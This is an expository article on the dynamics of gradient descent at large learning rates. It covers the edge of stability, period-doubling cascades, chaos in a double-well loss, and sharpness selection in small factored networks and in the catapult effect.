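# Period doubling, the edge of stability and chaos in gradient descent at large learning rates

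## Gradient descent as an iterated map

Gradient descent is the basic algorithm for training neural networks. A network has adjustable numbers, its parameters, sometimes billions of them, and a loss function L measures how badly the network fits its training data at a given setting of those numbers. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a step the opposite way, computes the gradient afresh at the new place, and repeats:

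θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the parameters after t steps, and η is the learning rate (or step size), which the user chooses. With a small η, the loss decreases smoothly. With a larger η, the parameters overshoot and oscillate, and on some losses, raising η further produces oscillations of longer and longer period and eventually chaos. This matters in practice because networks trained at ordinary learning rates operate close to the first of these transitions, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*.

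The update formula is a map, a rule that takes one point in parameter space to another, and training applies it repeatedly. The map is deterministic when every step uses all the training data ("full-batch" training). Most practitioners instead compute each gradient from a small random batch, which makes training a random dynamical system. Most of the exact theory omits this randomness.

Much of the older theory also replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent approaches as η goes to zero. Each step corresponds to a time η along the flow, so 100 steps at η = 0.01 and 50 steps at η = 0.02 both reach time 1. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes gradient descent as the simplest numerical scheme (Euler's) for following the flow. Along gradient flow the loss can only fall, and the path never circles back or alternates.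 Any oscillation in full-batch gradient descent therefore comes from the finite size of the steps.

A fixed point of a map is a point that the map sends to itself. The fixed points of gradient descent are the points where the gradient of the loss is zero, namely its minima, maxima and saddles. This condition does not depend on the learning rate η, so changing η does not create or remove fixed points. It does affect whether iterates that start near a fixed point converge to it.

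### The threshold 2/η

The simplest loss with a minimum is a parabola in one variable, L(x) = ½a(x − m)². Its minimum lies at m, and its curvature (second derivative) is a everywhere. The gradient is a(x − m), so one step takes x to x − ηa(x − m). Subtracting m from both sides gives

xₜ₊₁ − m = (1 − ηa)(xₜ − m)

Every step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa, the multiplier of the fixed point. The error shrinks if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/η. If a exceeds 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, and each step carries x across the minimum to a point further away on the other side.

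Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a curvature of 20, for which the critical learning rate is 0.1, and compare η = 0.09 with η = 0.11. A few more values fill in the picture:

| η | Multiplier 1 − 20η | Size of error after 10 steps, from 1 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.006 | approaches from one side |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | reaches the minimum in one step |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 0.107 | alternates sides and converges |
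| 0.10 | −1 | 1 | alternates between two points forever |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | 6.19 | alternates sides and diverges |

With many parameters, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, takes the place of a. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. On a quadratic loss, each of these directions evolves separately, with its own multiplier. In the same example, a second direction has curvature 1, so its multiplier at η = 0.11 is 0.89. Gradient descent converges along this direction but diverges along the steep one, so the run as a whole diverges. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore determines whether gradient descent is stable, and the threshold is 2/η.

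A large learning rate is useful because it speeds up convergence along the flat direction. At η = 0.09 the error in that direction shrinks by 9% a step and falls to a tenth in about 25 steps. At η = 0.009 the same reduction takes about 255 steps. Because the steepest direction limits how large η can be, it also limits how fast the error along the flattest direction can shrink.

For losses that are not parabolas, optimization theory has the descent lemma. Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, state it for a loss whose curvature nowhere exceeds some number l:

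L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) − η(1 − ηl/2)‖∇L(θₜ)‖²

If the loss were linear, a step would lower it by η‖∇L‖². Curvature can reduce this drop by at most ½lη²‖∇L‖², so the loss is guaranteed to fall by at least the difference. This guaranteed drop is positive whenever 0 < η < 2/l and largest at η = 1/l. On the parabola above, the actual drop equals the guaranteed one. From an error of 1 with η = 0.09, the loss falls from 10 to 6.4, and the formula gives a drop of 0.009 × 400 = 3.6.

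Wang and Roberts state the lemma for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, but the argument requires only the upper bound on curvature along the step. This gives the local version that matters for networks, in which a step lowers the loss if the sharpness along it stays below 2/η. Above 2/η, the lemma does not guarantee a decrease, but it does not predict divergence either, although gradient descent does diverge there on a parabola.

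### What a quadratic leaves out

On a quadratic loss, the gradient map is linear in the error, so each step multiplies the error by the same number. As the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum remarks in *Universal Behavior in Nonlinear Systems*, n iterations of a linear map therefore multiply by the nth power of that number. The error shrinks toward zero or grows without bound, except when the multiplier is exactly −1, in which case it alternates in sign at constant size. Once an oscillation on a parabola begins to grow, it keeps growing, because the curvature is the same everywhere.

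On most losses the curvature varies from place to place. An overshoot can land where the loss is flatter and the next step is relatively shorter, so later overshoots may stop growing. This is why, according to *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026), the quadratic approximation gives the first stability threshold but does not describe the dynamics beyond it. It is also why sharpness staying below 2/η throughout training is only one possible explanation of successful training. This is the traditional explanation, which *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) rejects.

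According to Feigenbaum, a one-variable map that always increases behaves simply under iteration, and complicated behaviour requires a map that rises and then falls. The gradient map has slope 1 − ηL″(x), where L″ is the curvature, so it switches between rising and falling wherever the curvature crosses 1/η. This is half the stability threshold, and a curvature that varies a lot will easily cross it.

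A cubic loss is enough to see the consequences. Take L(x) = x³/3 − x²/2, which has a minimum at x = 1 with curvature 1 and a maximum at x = 0, and which falls without limit to the left of 0. The update is

x → (1 + η)x − ηx²

The multiplier at the maximum is 1 + η, so the maximum is unstable at every learning rate. At the minimum it is 1 − η, so the minimum is stable for η below 2, in line with the rule. A stable fixed point is the simplest kind of attractor, a set that nearby trajectories approach. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction, and all runs that start in the same basin have the same eventual behaviour.

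Gradient flow carries every positive starting point of this cubic to the minimum. Gradient descent with η up to 2 does so only from starting points between 0 and 1 + 1/η. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 lowers the upper end of this basin from 11 to 2. With η = 1, a run that begins at 2.5 jumps over both the minimum and the maximum to −1.25 and then diverges to −∞.

### Period doubling

As η passes 2 on the cubic loss, the multiplier at the minimum falls below −1. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, lists three ways for a fixed point to lose stability. A multiplier can pass +1, so that deviations grow in one direction; it can pass −1, so that they grow while switching sides; or a pair of complex multipliers can exceed 1 in magnitude, so that deviations spiral outward. At a minimum with positive curvature, gradient descent can lose stability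 only by a multiplier passing −1 as η rises. The Hessian is symmetric, so every multiplier 1 − ηλ is real, and positive curvature λ keeps it below 1.

Applying the map twice gives a two-step map whose slope at the fixed point is, by the chain rule, the square of the multiplier. This slope therefore reaches +1 when the multiplier reaches −1. Beyond that value, the two-step map acquires two new fixed points, one on each side of the old one. A single step takes each of them to the other, so they form a period-two orbit. This is a period-doubling bifurcation, where a bifurcation is a change in the kind of long-run behaviour as a parameter varies. The terms of the loss beyond the quadratic determine which of two cases occurs. In the first, the new orbit is stable, and its width grows from zero like the square root of the distance past the threshold. In the second, there is no stable orbit nearby,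 and the iterate moves away from the fixed point's neighbourhood.

For the cubic loss at η = 2.3, the iterates end up alternating between about 0.688 and 1.182. The multiplier of a cycle is the product of the map's slopes at its points. Here the slopes are 0.136 and −2.136, so the multiplier is about −0.29. Its magnitude is below 1, so the cycle is stable, even though a step from 1.182 more than doubles any small deviation.

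What happens at larger η is a famous story under another name. Substituting y = ηx/(1 + η) turns the update into

y → r·y(1 − y), with r = 1 + η

which is the logistic map, a textbook model of an animal population from one year to the next. Rothman derives it by taking the differential equation for population growth and replacing continuous time with yearly steps, and the same replacement turns gradient flow into gradient descent. The fixed point gives way to a two-cycle at r = 3. At r = 1 + √6 the multiplier of the two-cycle reaches −1 in its turn, and a stable four-cycle takes over, then an eight-cycle, and so on:

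| New period | Appears at r | Gap since the last doubling | Last gap ÷ this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00000 | | |
| 4 | 3.44949 | 0.44949 | |
| 8 | 3.54409 | 0.09460 | 4.751 |
| 16 | 3.56441 | 0.02032 | 4.656 |
| 32 | 3.56876 | 0.00435 | 4.668 |

The gaps shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings, together called the period-doubling cascade, occur before r ≈ 3.56995 (η ≈ 2.56995 on the cubic loss). The ratio in the last column tends to 4.6692016…, the Feigenbaum constant. *Period Doubling in One and Several Dimensions* (Lanford, 1983) describes this rate as apparently universal. For maps of one variable, the conditions for it are mild. The map must be smooth, have a single hump that is rounded at the top like a parabola, and satisfy a technical condition on its derivatives. The constant also appears outside mathematics. Rothman reports an experiment on convection in a heated fluid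 whose period doublings gave a ratio of about 4.4.

Period doublings at this rate in a training run are good evidence that the run reaches chaos through the cascade, but almost no evidence about the loss function, because nearly any one-humped map would produce the same rate.

### Chaos

Beyond the end of the cascade, most values of r give motion that never repeats. The standard measure of this behaviour is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. For a map of one variable, it is the long-run average of the logarithm of the slope's absolute value, so for gradient descent it is the average of ln|1 − ηL″(x)| over the points the run visits. The exponent is negative for a stable fixed point or cycle, and bounded motion with a positive exponent is called chaotic. At r = 4 the exponent of the logistic map is ln 2, so the gap between two neighbouring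 runs doubles at each step on average. A difference of one part in ten billion therefore grows to about the width of the whole interval in about 33 steps.

The definition requires a bounded trajectory because a positive exponent alone does not imply chaos. The diverging run on the parabola with η = 0.11 has a positive exponent, ln 1.2, but is perfectly predictable. Chaos needs both stretching and something that folds the trajectory back. It also differs from noise because the rule contains no randomness. A single chaotic run is hard to forecast, but the fraction of time it spends in each region is typically stable.

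As the step size increases, windows of regular behaviour interrupt the chaos, including a stable three-cycle near r = 3.83. Above r = 4, almost every starting point escapes to infinity. The same broad order of events occurs with some losses other than the cubic. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) contains simulations of gradient descent on non-convex losses in one variable, where the first bifurcation came just above η = 2/curvature, periodic orbits followed, and the sharper minima gave positive Lyapunov exponents at larger learning rates.

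### From stability to learning

A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit its training data about equally well but treat new inputs differently. Except from rare starting points, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum sharper than 2/η, though it can settle at a flatter one. The boundaries between basins also change with η. Hofmann concludes from several solvable models that the learning rate determines the attractors of training and influences which internal representations training produces. Those models are far smaller and simpler than the networks used in practice, so it remains an open question whether the learning rate, besides determining which minima are stable, also determines what a practical network learns.

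Exact calculations and proofs can establish how gradient descent behaves at large learning rates in models with a few parameters. Measurements on real networks, and theories that predict those measurements, help show how far these results carry over. Experiments that change only the learning rate are the most direct test of whether it causes an observed effect. The further inference from learned solutions to learned goals rests mostly on argument.

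## An exactly solved loss: from convergence to chaos

The most complete exact calculation concerns a loss with one parameter and two minima:

L(x) = ¼(x² − 1)²

This is the training loss of a very small network. Suppose the network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and that the correct output for an input of 1 is 1. If the two weights start equal, gradient descent keeps them equal, and their common value x moves exactly as if it were descending L. (Unequal weights make a richer model, the two-factor loss, which contains this one as a special case.)

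The minima lie at x = 1 and x = −1, both with a loss of zero. Between them is a maximum at 0 with a loss of 0.25, so the graph has two wells with a barrier in the middle. The curvature is 3x² − 1, which equals 2 at both minima and grows outward. The gradient is x(x² − 1), so one step of gradient descent is

x → x − ηx(x² − 1) = (1 + η)x − ηx³

Hofmann works out what this cubic map does at every learning rate:

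| η | Exact value | What changes above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.828 | 2√2 − 2 | the loss can rise at some steps |
| 1 | 1 | the minima are unstable, and a stable two-cycle surrounds each |
| 1.236 | √5 − 1 | a four-cycle replaces the two-cycle |
| 1.3023 | known numerically | the doublings are complete and chaos begins |
| 1.598 | √27/2 − 1 | chaotic runs can cross between the wells |
| 2 | 2 | almost every run diverges |

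Most of the mathematics is decades old. May's *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* (1976) described the same route in population models of one variable, from stable points through a hierarchy of stable cycles to apparently random fluctuations. Rescaling x turns the gradient map, up to a sign, into a cubic family that May and then Rogers and Whitley studied without reference to optimization. The threshold at 1.598 goes back to Rogers and Whitley's *Chaos in the cubic mapping* (1983). The link to training also predates Hofmann's paper. *From Stability to Chaos* (Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) derived the same map from quadratic regression and proved the boundaries at 0.828, 1 and 2.

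The order of the regimes is therefore an algebraic fact about the map. It is evidence about networks only to the extent that their training resembles iterating this map. The resemblance is partial at best, since the model has a single variable and its only data is one target value.

### Convergence below η = 1

The multiplier at both minima is 1 − 2η, so they are stable for η below 1, which matches the rule that the learning rate must be below 2/curvature. Runs that start further from zero than √(1 + 2/η) diverge, and runs that start at exactly that distance alternate between x and −x forever. Runs that start closer to zero converge to one of the minima, except those from isolated points that land exactly on the maximum.

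Gradient flow takes every positive start to +1 and every negative start to −1, but gradient descent can reach the opposite minimum because its steps are finite. Each step multiplies x by 1 − η(x² − 1), which is negative when x² exceeds 1 + 1/η, so a run that starts far enough out jumps over the barrier between the minima on its first step.

At η = 0.5, jumping begins at √3 ≈ 1.732 and divergence at √5 ≈ 2.236. A run from 1.9 goes to −0.58, then −0.77, then −0.93, and settles at −1. A run from 2.15 goes to −1.744, just beyond −√3, so the next step jumps back to 0.037 and the run settles at +1. Positive starting points up to 1.732 therefore lead to +1, and those from there to about 2.148 lead to −1. Beyond that, the two outcomes alternate in ever narrower bands up to 2.236.

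With η = 0.1, jumping begins only at 3.317. A start at 1.9 therefore ends at +1 with η = 0.1 and at −1 with η = 0.5, although both minima are stable at both learning rates. So the learning rate can determine which of two equally good minima gradient descent reaches, even when it is well below the value at which either becomes unstable. But the start must be high up the outer wall. At 1.9, the loss is about seven times the height of the barrier.

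Convergence also does not require the loss to fall at every step. To find out when it does, Hofmann follows r = x² − 1, whose square is four times the loss. One step multiplies r by

q(r) = η²r² + (η² − 2η)r + 1 − 2η

and the loss falls as long as q lies between −1 and 1. For starts that converge, q never exceeds 1. Its lowest possible value is −η − η²/4, and this stays at or above −1 until η reaches 2√2 − 2 ≈ 0.828.

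The descent lemma cannot establish this result because it requires curvature below 2/η along the step. Near the outer limit of convergence, the curvature is close to 2 + 6/η, which is above 2/η at any learning rate. The loss still falls because a step from so far out crosses the flat middle of the graph. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) shows that, for any smooth loss, a step lowers the loss if and only if a weighted average of the curvature along it, with most weight near the starting point, is below 2/η.

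A run at η = 0.95 from x = 1.246 fails this test on its first step. The weighted average is 2.24, which exceeds 2/η = 2.11, so the loss rises from 0.076 to 0.106. The loss falls to 0.002 on the next step, and the run converges. Chen and colleagues call the range of η between 0.828 and 1 the catapult phase.

### A cycle on both sides of 2/η

Above η = 1, a run can no longer settle at either minimum, except from rare starting points. Near each of them there is now a period-two orbit. Call the points of the right-hand one x₋ and x₊, with x₋ the smaller. Each is the image of the other:

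x₊ = (1 + η)x₋ − ηx₋³

x₋ = (1 + η)x₊ − ηx₊³

Adding the two equations and dividing by η(x₋ + x₊) gives x₋² − x₋x₊ + x₊² = 1. Subtracting them and dividing by η(x₊ − x₋) gives x₋² + x₋x₊ + x₊² = 1 + 2/η. These two identities fix the product of the points at 1/η and the sum of their squares at 1 + 1/η, and therefore

x± = ½[√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η)]

The second root is zero at η = 1 and imaginary for η < 1, so the cycle emerges from the minimum at exactly the learning rate where the minimum loses stability.

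For the cycle's own stability, multiply the slopes of the map at its two points. The slope at x is 1 + η − 3ηx², and the product is

(1 + η)² − 3η(1 + η)(x₋² + x₊²) + 9η²x₋²x₊² = 9 − 2(1 + η)²

This multiplier is 1 at η = 1, falls to 0 at η ≈ 1.121, where runs approach the cycle fastest, and reaches −1 at η = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236. The two-cycle is stable for 1 < η < √5 − 1.

At η = 1.1 the numbers are as follows:

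| | x₋ | x₊ |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.815 | 1.116 |
| Curvature | 0.99 | 2.74 |
| Slope of the map | −0.09 | −2.01 |
| Loss | 0.028 | 0.015 |

The threshold 2/η is 1.82 here, so one point is flatter than the threshold and the other is sharper. On a parabola with curvature 2.74, gradient descent would diverge at this learning rate. On the double well, a step from the sharp point doubles any small deviation from the cycle, but the next step, from the flat point, removes about nine tenths of it. Over a full cycle the deviation shrinks to 0.18 of its size. Hofmann proves that the two curvatures lie on opposite sides of 2/η for every η above 1, which is the simplest form of hovering around the threshold.

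The plain average of the two curvatures is 1.86, slightly above 2/η, which is 1.82. The curvature averaged uniformly along the whole segment between the points equals 2/η exactly. On the double well, this follows from the algebra above, because the average of 3x² − 1 between x₋ and x₊ is x₋² + x₋x₊ + x₊² − 1, which equals 2/η by the second identity. Litman proves that, for any smooth loss with any number of parameters, gradient descent returns to a point after two steps exactly when the Hessian, averaged uniformly along the first step, multiplies that step by 2/η.

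The general result is not very surprising, because any run that alternates between two points must have average curvature near 2/η along its steps. If two steps cancel, the gradients at their starting points are equal and opposite, and the average curvature between those points is the change in gradient divided by the distance. Finding this curvature in a network is good evidence that the run is alternating, but it does not explain how the alternation began or why it does not grow.

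The growth question does have an answer in one variable. Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, prove that a period-two orbit exists just above the threshold if the third derivative at the minimum is not zero and

3(L‴)² > L″L⁗

For the double well, the two sides of the condition are 108 and 12. A nonzero third derivative makes the loss flatter on one side of the minimum, and the oscillation shifts toward that side; at η = 1.1 the midpoint of the cycle is 0.965 instead of 1. A large positive fourth derivative works against this, because it makes the loss steeper on both sides as the oscillation grows. The parabola fails the condition because its third and fourth derivatives are both zero. The loss x²/2 + x⁴ also fails, and a run that starts near its minimum diverges as soon as η passes the threshold.

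Many squared-error losses in one variable satisfy this condition, so their oscillations start gently. Chen and Bruna consider losses of the form (g(x) − y)² and show that for many familiar functions g, including the sigmoid, tanh, sine and exponential, a period-two orbit exists just above the threshold. For the double well, they also prove that gradient descent converges to the cycle from a wider range of starting points than a local approximation could cover. Networks have many variables, so whether the same balance of derivatives holds for them has to be measured.

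The double well differs from the training runs of Cohen and colleagues in two ways. First, its minima always have curvature 2, so the only way to cross the threshold is to choose a larger η. In their networks, η stays fixed while the sharpness rises to 2/η, and Hofmann states that his analysis does not cover this rise. Second, the double well's loss at η = 1.1 alternates indefinitely between 0.028 and 0.015, while a network's loss keeps falling as it oscillates because the network can descend in other directions.

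### From two-cycle to chaos

At η ≈ 1.236, a four-cycle replaces the two-cycle. The next doublings occur at 1.28803, 1.29923, 1.30163 and 1.30214, and they accumulate at about 1.30228. The ratios of successive gaps, starting from the first loss of stability at η = 1, are 4.54, 4.64, 4.66 and 4.67, and approach the Feigenbaum constant.

Farid simulated this loss at η = 1.05 and η = 1.27 and found cycles of two and four points, where the calculation predicts them. The power spectra of the two runs have peaks at frequencies of one half and one quarter per step. Such peaks are a useful signature of these cycles because researchers can look for them in a training loss even when they can't write down the map.

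Between the appearance of the four-cycle and the onset of chaos, η rises by only about 5%. Raising the learning rate from 1 in steps of 10% gives 1.1, 1.21 and 1.331. The first two values produce a two-cycle and the third is beyond the end of the cascade, so these runs would miss the four-cycle entirely. Noise makes the later doublings even harder to see. In the classical theory of noisy period doubling, as Hofmann reports it, each level of the cascade tolerates about 6.6 times less noise than the one before. So if a network trained on random batches shows no cascade, that is weak evidence that its underlying map has none.

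While runs stay in their wells, each well has at most one stable cycle, so the starting point can decide which well a run ends in but not which stable cycle it reaches there. This follows from a theorem by the mathematician David Singer. For maps with a negative Schwarzian derivative, a condition on the first three derivatives, every stable cycle must attract either a point where the slope of the map is zero or an end of the interval. Hofmann checks this condition for the cubic map. The map's slope is zero at two points, x = ±√((1 + η)/(3η)), one in each well, and the barrier at 0 is unstable.

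### When the wells join

Between 1.3023 and 1.598, a run can be chaotic without ever leaving its well. To see why, consider the map on the interval from 0 to √(1 + 1/η). It rises from 0 to a single peak and falls back to 0 at the far end. The height of the peak is

E = 2(1 + η)^(3/2) / (3√(3η))

and no step from inside the interval can land higher than E. As long as E is below √(1 + 1/η), every step from the interval lands in it again, and x stays positive forever. At η = 1.5, for example, the peak is 1.242 and the interval ends at 1.291.

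The peak divided by the length of the interval is 2(1 + η)/√27, which reaches 1 at η = √27/2 − 1 ≈ 1.598. Beyond this value, a run that comes close enough to the top of the hump lands outside the interval and crosses the barrier into the other well on its next step. At η = 1.7, the peak is 1.310, the interval ends at 1.260, and a step from 1.310 lands at −0.283.

Because the loss is symmetric, the left-hand well opens at the same learning rate, and the two chaotic attractors merge into one. This is called an attractor-merging crisis. *Maximal Lyapunov exponent at Crises* describes one in the forced Duffing equation, a standard model of a driven oscillator with two wells, where a single attractor spanning both wells replaces the chaotic attractor in each.

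What does this mean for which solution gradient descent selects? Below 1.598, a chaotic run never reaches a minimum, but it does stay with one of them. Above 1.598, one can say only which well the run is in at a given step. The crossing need not even be irregular, since stable cycles interrupt this chaos too. At η = 1.7 the run settles into a cycle of six points:

0.725 → 1.310 → −0.283 → −0.725 → −1.310 → 0.283 → 0.725

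Suppose the user now lowers η to 0.5, as one might at the end of training. The run converges to +1 from the three positive points and to −1 from the three negative ones. The result therefore depends on the starting point and the number of steps taken before the change, which together determine where in the cycle the run is. Waiting three more steps before lowering η flips the sign of the result. In a chaotic regime the result would also depend on the starting point and the timing, but without the regular pattern.

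The double well cannot, however, show selection of one kind of minimum over another, because its two minima have the same loss and the same sharpness. If one well were sharper, runs would in general become able to escape the two wells at different learning rates. There could then be a range of η in which runs leave one well and do not come back, which would be selection. This is an extrapolation from the geometry of the peak and does not follow from the symmetric model.

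The distinction between crossing and staying does not depend on the exact form of the loss. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) has an example with two wells and an added small-scale term that varies too finely for the steps to resolve. Whether runs can cross the barrier between the wells depends on the relative strength of this term, with a critical value of 3√3/8, or about 0.65. In the simulations, some runs crossed the barrier and others stayed in their own well. Those that stayed still approached a stable long-run distribution, which was different for each well.

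### The last bounded learning rate

At η = 2 the map is x → 3x − 2x³, and it has an exact solution. Write x = √2·cos θ. The identity for the cosine of a tripled angle then turns the step into

√2·cos θ → −√2·cos 3θ

so that, apart from the sign, each step multiplies the angle by three. After t steps the angle is 3ᵗ times the initial one, and anyone who knows the starting point exactly can write down the position at any later time. Small errors in the starting point triple as well, which makes the Lyapunov exponent ln 3, so the closed formula does not make the run predictable in practice.

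The long-run statistics are also known exactly. The run spends equal time in the two wells, and its visits have density 1/(π√(2 − x²)), which is highest near the outer ends ±√2. The run is within 0.1 of a minimum only about 13% of the time, and its average loss is 0.125, half the height of the barrier. The iterates stay bounded, but the run is nearly useless as optimization unless the user later lowers the learning rate.

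Runs escape above η = 2 for a reason much like the one that joins the wells. As η grows, the limit beyond which runs diverge, √(1 + 2/η), moves inward while the peak E moves outward, and the two meet at √2 when η = 2. Above that, the map can send a run from inside the limit to outside it, and Chen and colleagues prove that almost every run then diverges. Just past such a threshold, as Hofmann notes, runs linger where the attractor used to be before escaping, so a run that has stayed bounded for many steps can still diverge later.

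### Deeper chains

The double well corresponds to a network of two layers. Hofmann extends the analysis to chains of 2n layers, each of which multiplies its input by the same weight x, with the loss

Lₙ(x) = (x²ⁿ − 1)² / (4n)

The curvature at the minimum x = 1 is 2n, so the minimum is stable for η below 1/n. Because this threshold is inversely proportional to the chain's depth n, we use the rescaled learning rate c = nη to compare depths. The minimum then loses stability at c = 1 for every n.

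It also helps to follow the network's output u = x²ⁿ and not the weight. One step of gradient descent takes u to

u·[1 − (c/n)·u^(1 − 1/n)·(u − 1)]²ⁿ

The bracket differs from 1 by an amount of order 1/n, and its exponent is 2n. Such powers approach an exponential as n grows, and the limit is the map

u → u·exp(2cu(1 − u))

This closely resembles the Ricker map from fisheries biology, which models populations where overcrowding in one generation leaves few survivors in the next. Similarly, an output far above the target of 1 is followed by an output near zero.

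The thresholds barely move between the shallowest chain and the infinitely deep one:

| Threshold, in units of c | Two layers | Limit of large depth |
|---|---|---|
| Loss can rise | 0.828 | 0.722 |
| Minimum loses stability | 1 | 1 |
| Two-cycle loses stability | 1.236 | 1.252 |
| Cascade ends | 1.302 | 1.327 |
| Almost all runs diverge | 2 | none |

Hofmann proves that individual thresholds, such as the end of the two-cycle, vary smoothly with 1/n when n is large, and that Singer's condition holds at every depth. The agreement between depths at the end of the cascade is shown only numerically. In this family, depth changes the scale of the learning rates but hardly affects the sequence of events. Because all the layers share one weight, the result does not cover what happens when layers differ.

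The last row has no divergence threshold because the limit map's output after one step is bounded whatever the previous output was, so no value of c makes runs diverge. A chain of finite depth does diverge if its output exceeds roughly √(2n/c), which goes to infinity as n grows. The weight at this boundary is very close to the minimum. With 100 layers and c = 1, divergence begins at an output of about 10.8, which the chain reaches when its weight is only 2.4% above the correct value. Raising c to 5 lowers the boundary to about 5.1, and a single step from below the target can then produce an output as high as 6.6, so even runs that start with a small output can diverge.

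## Which minimum is reached in small factored models

The double well's two minima are equally sharp, but minima of different sharpness appear once the network's two weights can differ. With weights x and y, and an input and a target of 1 as before, the loss is

L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)²

This two-factor loss is zero wherever xy = 1, so its minima form a curve. Only the branch with both weights positive is needed here. The network multiplies its input by xy, so every point on the curve represents the same function. The points differ only in the relative size of the two weights, and their sharpness depends on that relative size.

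Two numbers are enough to follow a run. The residual r = xy − 1 is the error of the output, and the imbalance Δ = x² − y² measures how unequal the weights are. At a minimum, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero along the curve and an eigenvalue of x² + y² across it. Since (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + 4x²y², and xy = 1 on the curve,

sharpness = √(Δ² + 4)

The balanced minimum x = y = 1 is the flattest, with sharpness 2. At x = 2, y = ½ the sharpness is 4.25, and at x = 4, y = ¼ it is 16.06. With η = 0.4 the threshold 2/η is 5, so gradient descent can settle at the first two of these minima but not at the third. Above η = 1 it cannot settle at any minimum on the curve, except from rare starting points.

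### Finite steps reduce the imbalance

One step takes x to x − ηry and y to y − ηrx. Adding and subtracting the two updates gives

x + y → (1 − ηr)(x + y)

x − y → (1 + ηr)(x − y)

and multiplying these together gives

Δ → (1 − η²r²)Δ

Hofmann builds the analysis of the two-factor loss on this exact identity. Under gradient flow, x² and y² both change at the rate −2rxy, so their difference stays constant and the starting imbalance determines which minimum the flow reaches. A finite step with a nonzero residual shrinks |Δ| as long as η|r| is below √2. Gradient descent therefore ends at a more balanced, flatter minimum than gradient flow from the same start.

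No noise or penalty on large weights enters this argument. In this model, the step size alone selects among solutions with equal loss.

The imbalance Δ shrinks only slightly when the residual dies out quickly. Starting from x = 3, y = 1, where Δ is 8, a run with η = 0.01 loses about 0.2% of its imbalance on the way to the curve, and a run with η = 0.1 loses about 4%, nearly all of it in the first step. The imbalance changes a lot only if the residual keeps coming back, as it does near an unstable minimum.

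### A burst that ends itself

Suppose a run starts very close to a minimum whose sharpness λ is above 2/η. Each step multiplies the small residual by roughly 1 − ηλ, which is below −1, so the residual grows and alternates in sign. Every swing reduces the imbalance |Δ| and with it the sharpness. Eventually the sharpness falls below 2/η and the oscillation begins to die out. But it is near its largest at that moment, so it keeps reducing the imbalance as it fades, and the final sharpness is some way below 2/η.

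Hofmann calculates how far below. Let ε = ηλ − 2 measure the distance from the threshold, with positive values on the unstable side, and let α = 2η⁴r² measure the strength of the oscillation. Averaging over the alternation in sign gives two equations for the slow changes, with time τ counted in pairs of steps:

dα/dτ = 4α(ε − α)

dε/dτ = −α(μ + 2ε), where μ = 2(1 − η²)/η²

Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time, and the result can be integrated. A burst begins and ends with α near zero, which ties its end point to its starting point. Hofmann states this selection law as an equation that both points satisfy. Solved for the end point, it reads

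ε_end = −ε_start / (1 + 4ε_start/μ)

A burst that starts just above the threshold therefore ends about equally far below it. The higher a burst starts, the lower it ends, though never below −μ/4, so the sharper of two unstable starting minima leads to the flatter final minimum.

Take η = 0.9, for which the threshold is 2.222 and μ is 0.469. A burst that starts at sharpness 2.333, where |Δ| is about 1.20, has ε_start = 0.1. The law gives ε_end = −0.054, which means a final sharpness of 2.162 and a final |Δ| of 0.82. Iterating the exact update from r = 0.02 gives nearly the same end point:

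| Step | Residual r | Imbalance \|Δ\| | Sharpness of the minimum with this imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 1.20 | 2.333 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 1.19 | 2.328 |
| 20 | 0.106 | 1.13 | 2.299 |
| 30 | 0.129 | 0.99 | 2.231 |
| 40 | 0.092 | 0.88 | 2.184 |
| end | 0 | 0.81 | 2.16 |

The loss rises about fiftyfold, from 0.0002 to 0.0107 at step 29, and the sharpness in the last column passes 2.222 two or three steps later. The loss alone would show a brief spike and a return to zero, but not that the run had moved to a different minimum.

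The law is a leading-order approximation for η just below 1 and for starts near the threshold. It is less accurate further away. At η = 0.6, starting from |Δ| = 3.2, it gives a final imbalance of 2.23, while Hofmann's direct simulation ends at 2.15. It can also fail completely below η ≈ 0.64, where a large enough burst can carry a run to the balanced point. No minimum is flatter than this one, so the run may not settle on the curve again and can diverge.

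Like the double well, the two-factor model also leaves unexplained how a network's sharpness climbs to the threshold in the first place.

### The catapult

Researchers knew a more violent form of this process earlier. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, analysed a network with n hidden units and no nonlinearity. In their simplest case it has one training example, with input 1 and target 0. Its output is f = u·v/√n, where u and v are the weight vectors of the two layers, and the loss is ½f². With λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which equals the sharpness once the error is zero, the exact updates are

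f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)·f

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

For a wide network, the terms divided by n are negligible at first. If η is below 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the starting value of λ, then f shrinks to zero and λ hardly moves. If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, f grows exponentially. After a number of steps proportional to log n, f² is comparable to n, and the second update begins to change λ noticeably. Its last factor is negative, so λ drops until it is below 2/η, and the loss then converges to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. If η is above 4/λ₀, the last factor is positive, λ grows along with f, and the run diverges.

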